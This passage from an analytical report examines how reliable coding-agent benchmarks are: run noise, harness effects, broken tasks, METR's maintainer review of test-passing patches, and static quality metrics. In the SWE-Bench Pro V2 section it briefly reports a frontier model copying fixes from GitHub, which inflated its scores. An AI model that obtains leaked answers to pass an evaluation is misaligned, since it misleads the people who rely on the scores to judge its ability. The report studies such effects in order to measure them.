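The standard error of a single run already includes this luck, so it shouldn't be added again. For example, one configuration tested by Bjarnason and colleagues averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. At that score, the formula gives a total standard error of 2.2 points. Luck in the run therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variance. Rerunning can't reduce the rest, which comes from the choice of tasks.

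*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) reports the two sources of uncertainty separately for a benchmark of 100 changes that engineers wrote for open-source projects. Each model attempted each task five times. The intervals for run-to-run variation range from ±0.4 to ±1.9 points, while those for the choice of tasks range from ±3.3 to ±5.5. A leaderboard that publishes only the run-to-run intervals makes its ranking look much more certain than it is.

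Repeated runs are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a change improved an agent on a fixed set of tasks. Detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36, according to a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). Repetition works best when researchers also compare models problem by problem. A single score near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of 4 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of the difference between two models at 1 to 2 points when researchers compare them problem by problem and average over many runs.

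### Harness effects

Even a statistically solid lead may come from the harness rather than the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the Verified leaderboard in nine harnesses, and Liu and colleagues found that it solved from 168 to 317 tasks, a spread of 29.8 percentage points. Some of this spread reflects the teams' effort and the date of submission. Three entries that combined this model with the same named harness solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Which of two harnesses scored higher also sometimes depended on the model, so no fixed correction can remove the harness's effect.

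Recent controlled comparisons mostly find smaller effects from the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) changed the harness while keeping the model fixed, and 8 of the 12 score differences on its larger set of tasks were within 5 points. Anthropic's Claude Code and the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent differed by less than 2 points on average. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst harnesses was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

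Changing the harness can have even larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the same model scored 52.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in one harness and 57.8% in another, and that the lower-scoring harness used 65 times as much input text. Simple connection problems can have a larger effect than these differences. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites one harness whose score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% when researchers connected it to the benchmark properly.

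An effect of a few points is as large as most of the leads companies advertise. When two models run in different harnesses and one leads by less than about 5 points, the safest conclusion is only that one combination of model and harness did better than the other.

### What broken tasks do near the top of the scale

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken might seem to cap scores at 70%, but the best model, at 80.3%, must have passed some of the broken tasks. How many depends on its results on the sound ones, because a score is a weighted average:

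score = (1 − b) × s + b × q

Here b is the share of broken tasks, s is the resolve rate on sound tasks and q is the resolve rate on broken ones. If b is 30%, the ceiling is 70% only when q is zero. At a score of 80.3%, an agent that resolved every sound task must have passed 34% of the broken ones, and an agent that resolved 90% of the sound tasks must have passed 58% of the broken ones. A reader can't tell from the total score which case applies.

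Lenient tests raise q, and overly strict ones lower it, but rarely to zero. On Verified, the 30 best submissions still resolved 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged as overspecified. An agent that kept that rate and resolved every other task would score about 84%. To score higher, it would have to guess or remember more of the missing details.

Leaked answers raise both s and q. During the work on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a frontier model copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. Only 237 of these still passed once the researchers blocked access. The 114 lost passes amount to 15.6 points on the 731-task benchmark, more than the 10.3 points by which the best score exceeded the supposed ceiling. Leaks can therefore have an effect large enough to explain that excess, though this doesn't show that the record-setting model copied anything.

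The repair of Pro suggests that most of its faults had lowered scores. Of the 480 tasks that the engineers and audits changed or discarded, 403 mainly had faults that can make a correct patch fail, and 56 mainly had faults that make a task too easy. Claude Opus 5 resolved all but four of the 642 repaired tasks, or 99.4%. This score isn't directly comparable with the earlier 80.3%, because the set of tasks is different, the instructions are fuller, and models may remember the public fixes. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the last 20% of the original benchmark measured an ability that models lacked.

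Faulty tests also disturb the order of agents with close scores. On Verified, Dong and colleagues found that the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS* reject 10.8% to 23.2% of an agent's passing patches, depending on the agent, while neighbours in the ranking are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the results reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that weren't tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. But the correction did help distinguish the leaders. Before it, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically tied with the first, and afterwards only five remained in the leading group.

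### Whether benchmarks agree on the ranking

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have both been tested on several benchmarks, with different results. Fable leads by 5 points in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), which uses private company code, but Astra leads by 17 in ExpertCrowd-SWE, published two months later. The table also includes *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of work at the level of a senior "staff" engineer.

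| Benchmark | Tasks | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Is the lead more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-SWE | 10 | 38.8% | 33.8% | Unclear, very few tasks |
| sudo L7 | 60 | 32.2% | 31.1% | No, effectively tied |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 | 99.1% | 96.9% | Yes, for Fable |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | 100 | 46.5% | 63.7% | Yes, for Astra |

Fable's lead on Real-SWE is weak evidence. Each model had eight runs on each of ten tasks, so the percentages correspond to 31 successes in 80 runs for Fable and 27 for Astra. Even if all 80 runs were independent, the margin of error on the lead would be about 15 points either way. A single task on which Fable succeeded in four more runs than Astra would account for the whole lead.

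The smaller lead on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is statistically stronger. Fable failed 6 tasks and Astra 20, so they can differ on at most 26 tasks. By the earlier rule of thumb, a lead of more than 10 tasks is significant, and Fable leads by 14. Astra's lead on ExpertCrowd-SWE is also significant. Its paired interval runs from 11.8 to 22.1 points, and Astra scored higher on 70 of the 100 tasks. The two benchmarks rank the models in opposite orders, and more runs would probably not change that.

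Several differences between Real-SWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE could affect the order:

- Harness: Real-SWE ran Fable in Claude Code and Astra in Codex CLI, their developers' own products. ExpertCrowd-SWE used one platform for both, with tools in each developer's usual format. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that tool design may explain part of a gap.
- Type of work: Real-SWE tasks involve business rules and outside services, such as a tax provider. ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks are changes to open-source projects in a sandbox without internet access.
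- Selection: ExpertCrowd-SWE kept tasks that were hard for current frontier models, and its engineers tried out each task on Claude Opus 5. This could have put related models at a disadvantage, although Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 67.3%.
- Scoring: ExpertCrowd-SWE gives partial credit. This is unlikely to explain the reversal, because Astra also earned full credit more often, in 23.4% of runs against 8.6% for Fable.

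The harness seems a plausible cause, since Fable also led on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, which used the developers' own products too. But the tasks in that benchmark also differ, so only an experiment that runs both models in both kinds of harness on the same tasks could show whether the harness is the cause.

Studies that compare more models find partial agreement between benchmarks. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares ten models on Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Most rank similarly on both, but Kimi K2 is fourth on one and eighth on the other. *EDIT-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models make requested code edits, reports a correlation of 0.32 with SWE-bench scores. Only 17 models have scores on both, so the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7.

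Benchmarks can also disagree because they use different scoring rules. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared how two benchmarks for making code faster rank the same eight submissions. The rank correlation was 0.45, where 1 means the orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Rescoring the second benchmark's existing results with a rule similar to the first's raised the correlation to 0.76.

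Models with tied totals can also differ in what they do well. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra are statistically tied on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but their scores differ by 40 points or more on 14 of the 100 tasks. A company whose work resembles the tasks where one model scored much higher could have good reason to prefer that model.

### Large gaps and long trends

Leads of 15 or 20 points usually hold up despite these problems, at least on the benchmark in question. On *sudo L7*, Claude Fable 5.2 passes 20.0 points more than Fable 5.1, and even a deliberately conservative interval of 17.3 points either way excludes zero. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by 20.8 points. Both models have the same developer and ran with the same tools and reasoning setting, on tasks whose solutions were never public.

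Replacing faulty tests with Aggarwal and Hu's loosened versions would not reverse a lead of more than 5.4 points among the top 30 submissions on Verified. Some submissions would gain more than others, but their gains would differ by at most 27 tasks, or 5.4 points.

Long trends hold up as well, though their size is less certain. Counted from the higher starting figure of 43.6%, the best score on the public Pro tasks rose by about 37 points in less than a year, far more than sampling error could produce. Some of that rise may have come from copied fixes and better harnesses. One model lost 15.6 points when its access to GitHub was blocked, and a better harness added 9.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Subtracting both amounts from the rise leaves about 12 points. These deductions are guesses based on other models, and together they are probably too large. Even with them, there is a clear improvement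 at passing tests, but it could be only a third as large as the published scores suggest.

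## Maintainers reviewing patches that passed the tests

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of the projects involved whether they would merge patches that coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers rejected more than half of the patches that had passed the tests. However, they also rejected a third of the human patches they saw, all of which their projects had already merged, so the result needs careful interpretation.

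### How METR ran the review

METR recruited four active maintainers by email. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The models' test scores on the 95 tasks are close to their scores on all 500, so the sample doesn't seem unusually easy or hard.

The patches came from existing runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR removed leftover debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it stood before the fix. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave a reason. They also estimated, from 0 to 100%, how far each patch had progressed towards being mergeable.

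METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch, only that humans had written some of them. It sent the patches out in waves, and no wave contained two patches for the same task. METR compared decisions across waves and found no sign that maintainers became harsher after seeing several patches for the same task.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. METR counted all other failing patches as rejected without having them reviewed, and used the 31 to check whether that was fair. Those 31 patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected valid work in only one of the tasks. This rate is much lower than one might expect from Aggarwal and Hu's finding that 23% of Verified tasks are overspecified, although a patch that fails an overspecified task can also be wrong. METR did not pick the 31 patches at random, and 27 tasks are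 too few to rule out a rate several times higher.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Competent maintainers can disagree about the same patch. To measure how much of the rejection was due to such disagreement, METR included a random half of the original human patches for the 95 tasks. The maintainers accepted 32 of these 47 patches (68%).

METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate of 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, which means the model gets patches accepted half as often as the human developers did. Test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests, so the divisor would be 100%.

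Before the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while maintainers found about 23% acceptable before the adjustment and 33% after it. Among passing patches, the acceptance rate was therefore about 39% before the adjustment and 58% after it. The adjusted figure means that maintainers would reject about 42% of passing patches, which METR's headline rounds up to "roughly half".

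Dividing by 68% assumes that the rejected human patches were good and that maintainers would reject equally good AI patches just as often. If those human patches fall short of what the projects now expect, the models' scores should not be raised to offset the rejections, and the raw gap of 35 points is the better figure. Probably some of the rejected human patches were good and others fell short.

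The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's standard error does not include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 points with a baseline of 81%. The gap's size is therefore less certain than the published error suggests, but chance in the human sample would not eliminate it.

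### Levels, rankings and trends

METR also converted its results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The table gives two horizons for each model, one counting a patch as a success if it passes the tests and the other if a maintainer accepts it.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
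|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The exact horizons in minutes are unreliable because most Verified tasks are short and METR had to extrapolate. METR stands by the general result that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

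The table also suggests that review can change a ranking. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests about equally often, but GPT-5's horizon based on maintainers' decisions does not exceed that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the previous year. METR judged GPT-5 substantially weaker at code quality than the Anthropic models. If that is right, maintainers reject different shares of different models' passing patches, and a buyer can't estimate how many patches are usable by applying the same reduction to every model's test score.

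The evidence on the rate of improvement is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval includes zero. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. Results also varied by project. In Sphinx and pytest, acceptance lagged test scores by more than 20 points a year, while in scikit-learn it rose faster than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

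*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, went further and concluded from the same five models that LLMs had not become better at programming for over a year. It left out one model at a time, fitted a trend to the other four and predicted the missing acceptance rate. A flat line predicted better than a rising one, with a mean squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129.

Those errors correspond to typical misses of 10 and 11 percentage points, which is hardly a difference, and five acceptance rates are too few to distinguish slow progress from none. The method also puts a rising line at a disadvantage in such a small sample, because leaving out the oldest or newest model forces the line to extrapolate. In a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Are LLMs not getting better?*, one commenter objected that the sample mixes companies' flagship models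 with cheaper ones, and noted that it stops before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where many users saw a jump in quality.

### Why maintainers rejected patches

METR sorted the rejections by main reason:

- Core functionality: the patch doesn't properly resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- Breaks other code: the patch damages something elsewhere in the project.
- Code quality: the code is, for example, verbose or ignores the project's conventions.
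- Other: the maintainer's reason fits none of these or is missing.

Only the code-quality category is mainly about maintainability. Many rejections were for faults in the program's behavior, which better tests could in principle have caught. The 24-point gap therefore does not measure the share of working code that is hard to maintain.

The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests and still failed on core functionality. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now had only quality problems. A count of accepted patches doesn't show this progress, even though a maintainer would probably rather tidy up a working patch than repair a broken one. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet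 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality.

Other reviews give a rough idea of how many passing patches are functionally wrong. *SWE-ABS* rejected 19.8% of them with stronger tests. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) checked some of those verdicts, using 60 Django patches that had passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones and 30 that had passed both. Language models used a set of rules to judge whether each patch was correct, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

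They decided that 8 of the 60 "wrong" patches were correct. In seven of these cases, the failing test checked a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the wording of a message, and in the other the test itself was broken. They also found that 3 of the 30 "correct" patches were wrong, because each mishandled an input that the official fix handles but no test had tried. If the same error rates held for all the patches in *SWE-ABS*, about a quarter of passing patches would be wrong. METR's maintainers rejected about 61% of passing patches before adjustment, so functional faults on that scale would explain a large part of the rejections but probably less than half. The comparison is rough because the agents and projects differ and one of the error rates depends on only three patches.

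The share of wrong patches may be lower in some kinds of work. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, reports that experts found 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. The true number could be higher, because the experts saw only patches whose two automated ratings differed by more than 20 points out of 100.

### How the setting differed from real review

When someone submits a pull request to a large project, automated checks normally run the tests and check style and formatting. METR could not keep these checks working on old versions of the code, so it told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests and asked them to review as best they could without the other checks. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a survey, notes that many patches that pass a benchmark's tests fail a project's wider checks because of style problems or hidden regressions. With working checks,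 the maintainers might therefore have rejected more patches, but an agent that could see the results might have fixed the problems before review.

METR also asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. This favoured the agents, since a maintainer would normally expect a bug fix to come with a test.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback. Human contributors normally revise their work after review, and OpenAI points out that pull requests in open-source projects often involve long exchanges between contributors and maintainers. METR's baseline uses the human patches that the projects finally merged, so it may often compare an agent's first draft with a human's revised work. A fairer baseline would use the first version that each human submitted. The maintainers might well have accepted fewer than 68% of those, which would have made the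 models look better.

METR makes a similar point about its own results. It expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems with quality and project conventions, and it does not claim that agents are unable to pass review. It claims only that readers who treat a test score as the share of real issues an agent can resolve may overestimate how useful the agent is without such instructions.

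The study also used old issues from one benchmark, only one harness, and no model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average.

### Eighteen larger tasks

METR's earlier *Research Update* (August 2025) compared tests with human judgement on much larger changes. It used 18 tasks from METR's trial of how AI affects developers' speed. Fifteen came from stdlib, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. On average, the projects' own developers had spent 1.3 hours on each task and changed more than 500 lines.

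An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand and judged none of the patches ready to merge, although four had passed the tests.

| Problem found | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
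| Documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style checks or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality | 64% | 50% |

One of the passing patches added a function that cuts text without splitting emoji and other characters made of several codes. It passed all 26 tests. But the agent had written its own code to count characters, although the library already had a function for that, and had added unnecessary input checks. The patch also had problems with its tests, documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it.

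Another patch added a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The agent's version returned the original list, while the human version returned nothing, and the two handled empty positions in the list differently. The tests covered neither difference, and METR's reviewer could not tell from the issue which behaviour was right. The reviewer did not count the differences against the agent, but a maintainer with firm views on either might have.

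These results are compatible with those of March 2026, although they look harsher. If maintainers accept 39% of passing patches, they will reject four in a row about one time in seven. The four patches here were also much larger, and the reviewers counted missing tests and documentation. Ignoring missing tests, as the later study did, would not have made any of the four acceptable, because each had at least three of the five kinds of problem.

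The reviewers in August were not maintainers of the projects, and they knew that an agent had written the patches. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the study, *METR Research Update*, objected that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted and suggested trying a different model. The agent's instructions may also help explain why documentation was missing or inadequate in most of the patches, since they covered testing and any style checks but not documentation.

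METR's estimates of repair time are perhaps more useful than its count of zero mergeable patches. METR estimated that the four passing patches needed 26 minutes of further work on average, about a third of the time the human developers had taken for a typical task. If so, the agent could still have saved a developer considerable time, provided reviewing its patch didn't take too long. The estimates are rough and don't come from the developers who wrote the original code.

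### Later models

METR does not appear to have repeated the review with models from 2026. The Spanish version of its list of research notes, *Notas de investigación*, includes no such study up to 16 November 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source maintainers built from projects they look after. The maintainers wrote down in advance what they would require of a patch, instead of reviewing each one. A patch that misses any criterion classed as a blocker scores zero. The other criteria affect the score but would not stop a merge. Tests and other automated checks cover behaviour, formatting and the size of the change, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

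In one task, the agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a C++ program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is correct, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of each message will go there. One of the maintainer's blockers rules this out, so the patch scores zero.

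That is a real maintainability problem, but a score of zero seems severe. In an actual review, the maintainer would probably leave a comment and the agent could fix the problem in minutes. The task description also doesn't specify how to treat multi-line warnings, though it does require the agent to use the function for every warning.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best FrontierCode score in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. That works out to about 87% on the easiest 50. Since a patch that misses a blocker scores zero, at least 87% of its attempts at those tasks must have met every requirement for a merge. This is far above the acceptance rates in METR's study. The tasks are different, and FrontierCode gives the agent the project's guidelines on tests and style, which may account for some of the difference. The result fits METR's expectation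 that better instructions would help, and it makes the 2025 acceptance rates a poor guide to what later agents can do.

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. Other models fell much further. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, dropped from 47.5% to 26.3%. Because the tasks and the criteria changed together, the effect of higher standards for merging can't be separated from the effect of larger tasks. A FrontierCode score also combines behaviour with quality, so unlike METR's study, it doesn't measure the gap between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer.

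### Whether a merge decision is a good standard

The maintainers in METR's study rejected 15 of 47 human-written patches that their own projects had merged. These decisions weren't necessarily arbitrary, since much of the disagreement seems to have been about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated the patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher.

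METR therefore lowered the standard and counted a patch as successful if it passed the tests and maintainers judged it at least 80% complete. Before any adjustment, this reduced the gap between test results and maintainer review from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About a third of the raw gap thus came from patches that maintainers thought were nearly done, and the rest came from patches with more serious problems.

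Each patch had only one reviewer, so the study can't show how often two maintainers would agree about the same patch. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between two reviewers, while Sphinx and pytest had one each. The adjusted gap was 43.1 points in pytest and 18.3 in scikit-learn. The difference could reflect the projects, the patches or one strict reviewer, and 47 human patches are too few to separate these explanations.

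Hiding a patch's author from reviewers also matters. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Most maintainers gave no reason for flagging or closing them, and others' reasons ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". METR withheld the authors' names but acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised an AI's style or remembered a human patch. Either could have widened the gap.

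Review standards also change. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers and found that reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened in projects where no agents were active, so Awan attributes the change to a wider trend. If maintainers are becoming more lenient, a rising acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents are writing better code. To tell the difference, researchers repeating METR's study would need to include the same human patches.

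Projects also differ in what they need. Scikit-learn has many contributors and must keep its code consistent. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Are LLMs not getting better?* described merging everything automatically in a one-person project and dealing with problems later. A patch that scikit-learn's maintainers would reject may be adequate for a one-person project like that.

Even careful reviewers can miss problems. In live projects, *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) found that agents' merged pull requests had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix compared with humans' merged pull requests, and *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that most tests merged with agents' performance fixes also pass on the unfixed code. A maintainer's acceptance is still better evidence of maintainability than a test score, because someone who knows the project has at least read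 the code with future changes in mind. But a maintainer who asks for a cleaner design is predicting that the current one will cause trouble, and METR did not follow the patches to see whether it would.

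## Measures of code quality added to the tests

METR had four maintainers review 296 patches. That kind of review is too slow for a benchmark that grades thousands of attempts, so researchers have tried to measure code quality automatically. Some methods compute metrics from the source code. Others check whether a change keeps a particular design, or have a language model judge the change against written criteria.

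### Numbers computed from the code

Static metrics are easy to compute because a tool can do it without running the program. Cyclomatic complexity, which dates from 1976, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. Code without branches has one path, and each `if` or loop adds another. SonarSource, which sells code analysis tools, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 as an attempt to measure how hard code is for a person to follow. This metric adds a point for each structure that breaks the straight-line flow, adds more when one such structure is inside another, and ignores shorthand that condenses several statements into one.

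Cognitive complexity and cyclomatic complexity can rank the same code differently. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) compares a loop that contains an `if` with a `switch` statement that has three cases. Cognitive complexity is 3 for the loop and 1 for the `switch`. Counting branches, as cyclomatic complexity does, gives 2 for the loop and 3 for the `switch`, so the `switch` ranks as more complex.

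Duplication is the share of code that repeats code elsewhere in the project. It matters because a developer who corrects one copy may have to find and correct the others.

The Maintainability Index combines several metrics into one number. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the "Maintainability Index"*, describes its origin. Around 1990, engineers at Hewlett-Packard rated the maintainability of some small systems written in C and Pascal. Two researchers computed 40 metrics for those systems and used regression to find the formula that best fitted the ratings. Microsoft's *Maintainability Index Range and Meaning* (2007) gives the version in its programming tool Visual Studio:

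index = max(0, (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) × 100/171)

L is the number of lines, C is the cyclomatic complexity, and V is the Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of symbols in the code. Visual Studio marks code green for scores of 20 or above, yellow for 10 to 19, and red for scores below 10.

For a function with 20 lines, a complexity of 5 and a volume of 500, the index deducts 48.5 points for lines, 1.2 for complexity and 32.3 for volume, which leaves 89.0, or 52 on the final scale. Doubling only the complexity, to 10, lowers the index by less than one point, while doubling both the lines and the volume lowers it by almost nine, to 43. The index is therefore mostly a measure of length. In the tax example, the hard-coded exception for Norway would lower the index because it adds two lines and a branch, but so would any necessary check of the same length.

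In *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability* (2007), Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser report that they used the Maintainability Index for four years as consultants and found that clients could not tell what to change to improve their score. They also object to averaging complexity over a whole system, because thousands of trivial functions can hide the few that cause most of the trouble. They were proposing their own model, but readers can check these objections against the index's formula.

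### Whether the metrics predict maintenance work

A long function usually has more branches than a short one and takes longer to work on. A metric can therefore correlate with maintenance effort without providing any more information than a line count. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes the standard remedy, partial correlation, which measures how closely a metric tracks an outcome after statistically removing the effect of size. It cites a 2001 study of a well-known set of metrics for object-oriented code, in which most of the metrics lost their association with faults once the researchers controlled for size.

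*Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, 2013) provides the most direct evidence on effort. The researchers paid six professional developers to maintain real Java systems for three to four weeks each. Different companies had built the four systems to the same specification. Each developer carried out three tasks on one system and repeated them on another, while a plug-in recorded the time spent on every file. The researchers then looked at 12 code smells, which are signs of poor design such as a class that does too much.

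Files that contained a smell were, on average, twice as long as those without one. After the researchers adjusted for file size and the number of changes, none of the 12 smells was significantly associated with more time, and one was associated with less. But the adjustment may hide some harm. If a poor design forces a developer to change a file five times instead of once, the analysis attributes the extra time to the number of changes and not to the design. The study also had little power for some smells. For example, the four systems contained only nine instances of the one kind of duplication it covered.

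*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012), an earlier comparison of the same systems, tested the Maintainability Index itself. According to Van Deursen's summary, it concluded that size had been underrated as a measure of maintainability and that the sophisticated metrics had been overrated.

*Revisiting the debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) used far more data and reached a more favourable result. The researchers followed about 730,000 Java methods (a method is a function that belongs to a class) through the history of 47 projects. They first showed that earlier studies disagreed because many had ignored method size and others had divided each metric by the number of lines, which doesn't remove the influence of size. For example, a one-line method with one path has a complexity of 1 per line, while a 20-line method with five paths has 0.25.

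Combining each metric with size in a regression improved the predictions, but by varying amounts. Nesting depth was less informative for long methods than for short ones, and a metric could predict how often a method would change without predicting how large the changes would be. But the study measured changes, not working time. A method may change often because customers keep asking for new features, even if every change is easy.

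Cognitive complexity has some support as a measure of how hard code is to understand. Muñoz Barón and colleagues combined ten studies with about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 code snippets. People took longer to understand snippets with higher cognitive complexity and rated them worse, but the results were mixed on whether people understood the code correctly. Longer snippets also take longer to read, so size may again explain part of the relationship.

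Static metrics can help a developer find functions that need attention. They are much less useful for comparing two agents on a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, where the average reference patch changes 11 lines.

### Checks for a particular design

A benchmark builder who knows which design a task calls for can check for it directly. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) does this with 21 small C++ projects written for the purpose. Each project tests one of nine design properties, such as whether a change reuses existing code, keeps responsibilities separate or avoids making one module depend on another. The agent receives an ordinary request that doesn't mention the property. It passes only if its code satisfies both hidden tests of behaviour and a hidden script that inspects the structure.

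In one task, the project can already filter records by status or priority, and the agent has to let users type a filter as text, such as `status=open, priority=3`. A good solution turns the text into the project's existing filter format and lets the existing code validate it. The script checks for signs that the agent took the shortcut of writing a second validator, including calls to `std::stoi`, which converts text to a number, and copies of the existing error messages. None of the 23 configurations tested passed this task.

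Ten of the projects involve a single change, and the other 11 involve a series of requests that each build on the agent's previous answers. In one series, the agent extends a function that adds two whole numbers so that it also handles other types of number. One generic definition can handle every type, but 17 of the 23 configurations wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. These copies passed all the tests but failed the structural check.

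The 23 configurations were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, run either as agents or through single requests. On average they passed 36.2% of the tasks. The best, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 running as agents, each passed 12 of 21. The pass rate was 53.5% for single changes and 20.6% for series of changes. The hardest property was avoiding unnecessary dependencies, with 2 passes in 46 attempts.

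In most of the failures, the code didn't compile or gave wrong results, which has nothing to do with maintainability. Zhu and colleagues let agents read the project but not compile or run anything, so an agent in normal use would have caught some of these errors. Of the 239 solutions that passed the behavioural tests, 64 (27%) failed the structural check, and this figure is more relevant to maintainability. Three of the 21 projects account for 48 of these 64 failures, so the rate would be quite different with a slightly different set of tasks.

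The structural checks can also reject good solutions, like the narrow tests that audits found in SWE-bench. Some C++ programmers would prefer separate definitions for four number types, because a generic function also accepts unintended types. The researchers tried each check on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses they had prepared, but a check could still reject a good design they hadn't thought of. Five of the 21 tasks were not solved by any configuration, which could mean that agents are weak at this kind of design or that some checks are too narrow.

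### Edits that the tests don't need

Unnecessary changes are a quality problem that can be detected without knowing the right design in advance. Every extra line takes time to review and may do something nobody asked for. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 6,728 patches, written by 18 models, that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and another 932 from the DeepSWE benchmark. The researchers work at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and all the patches in the main study came from GitHub's agent, Copilot CLI.

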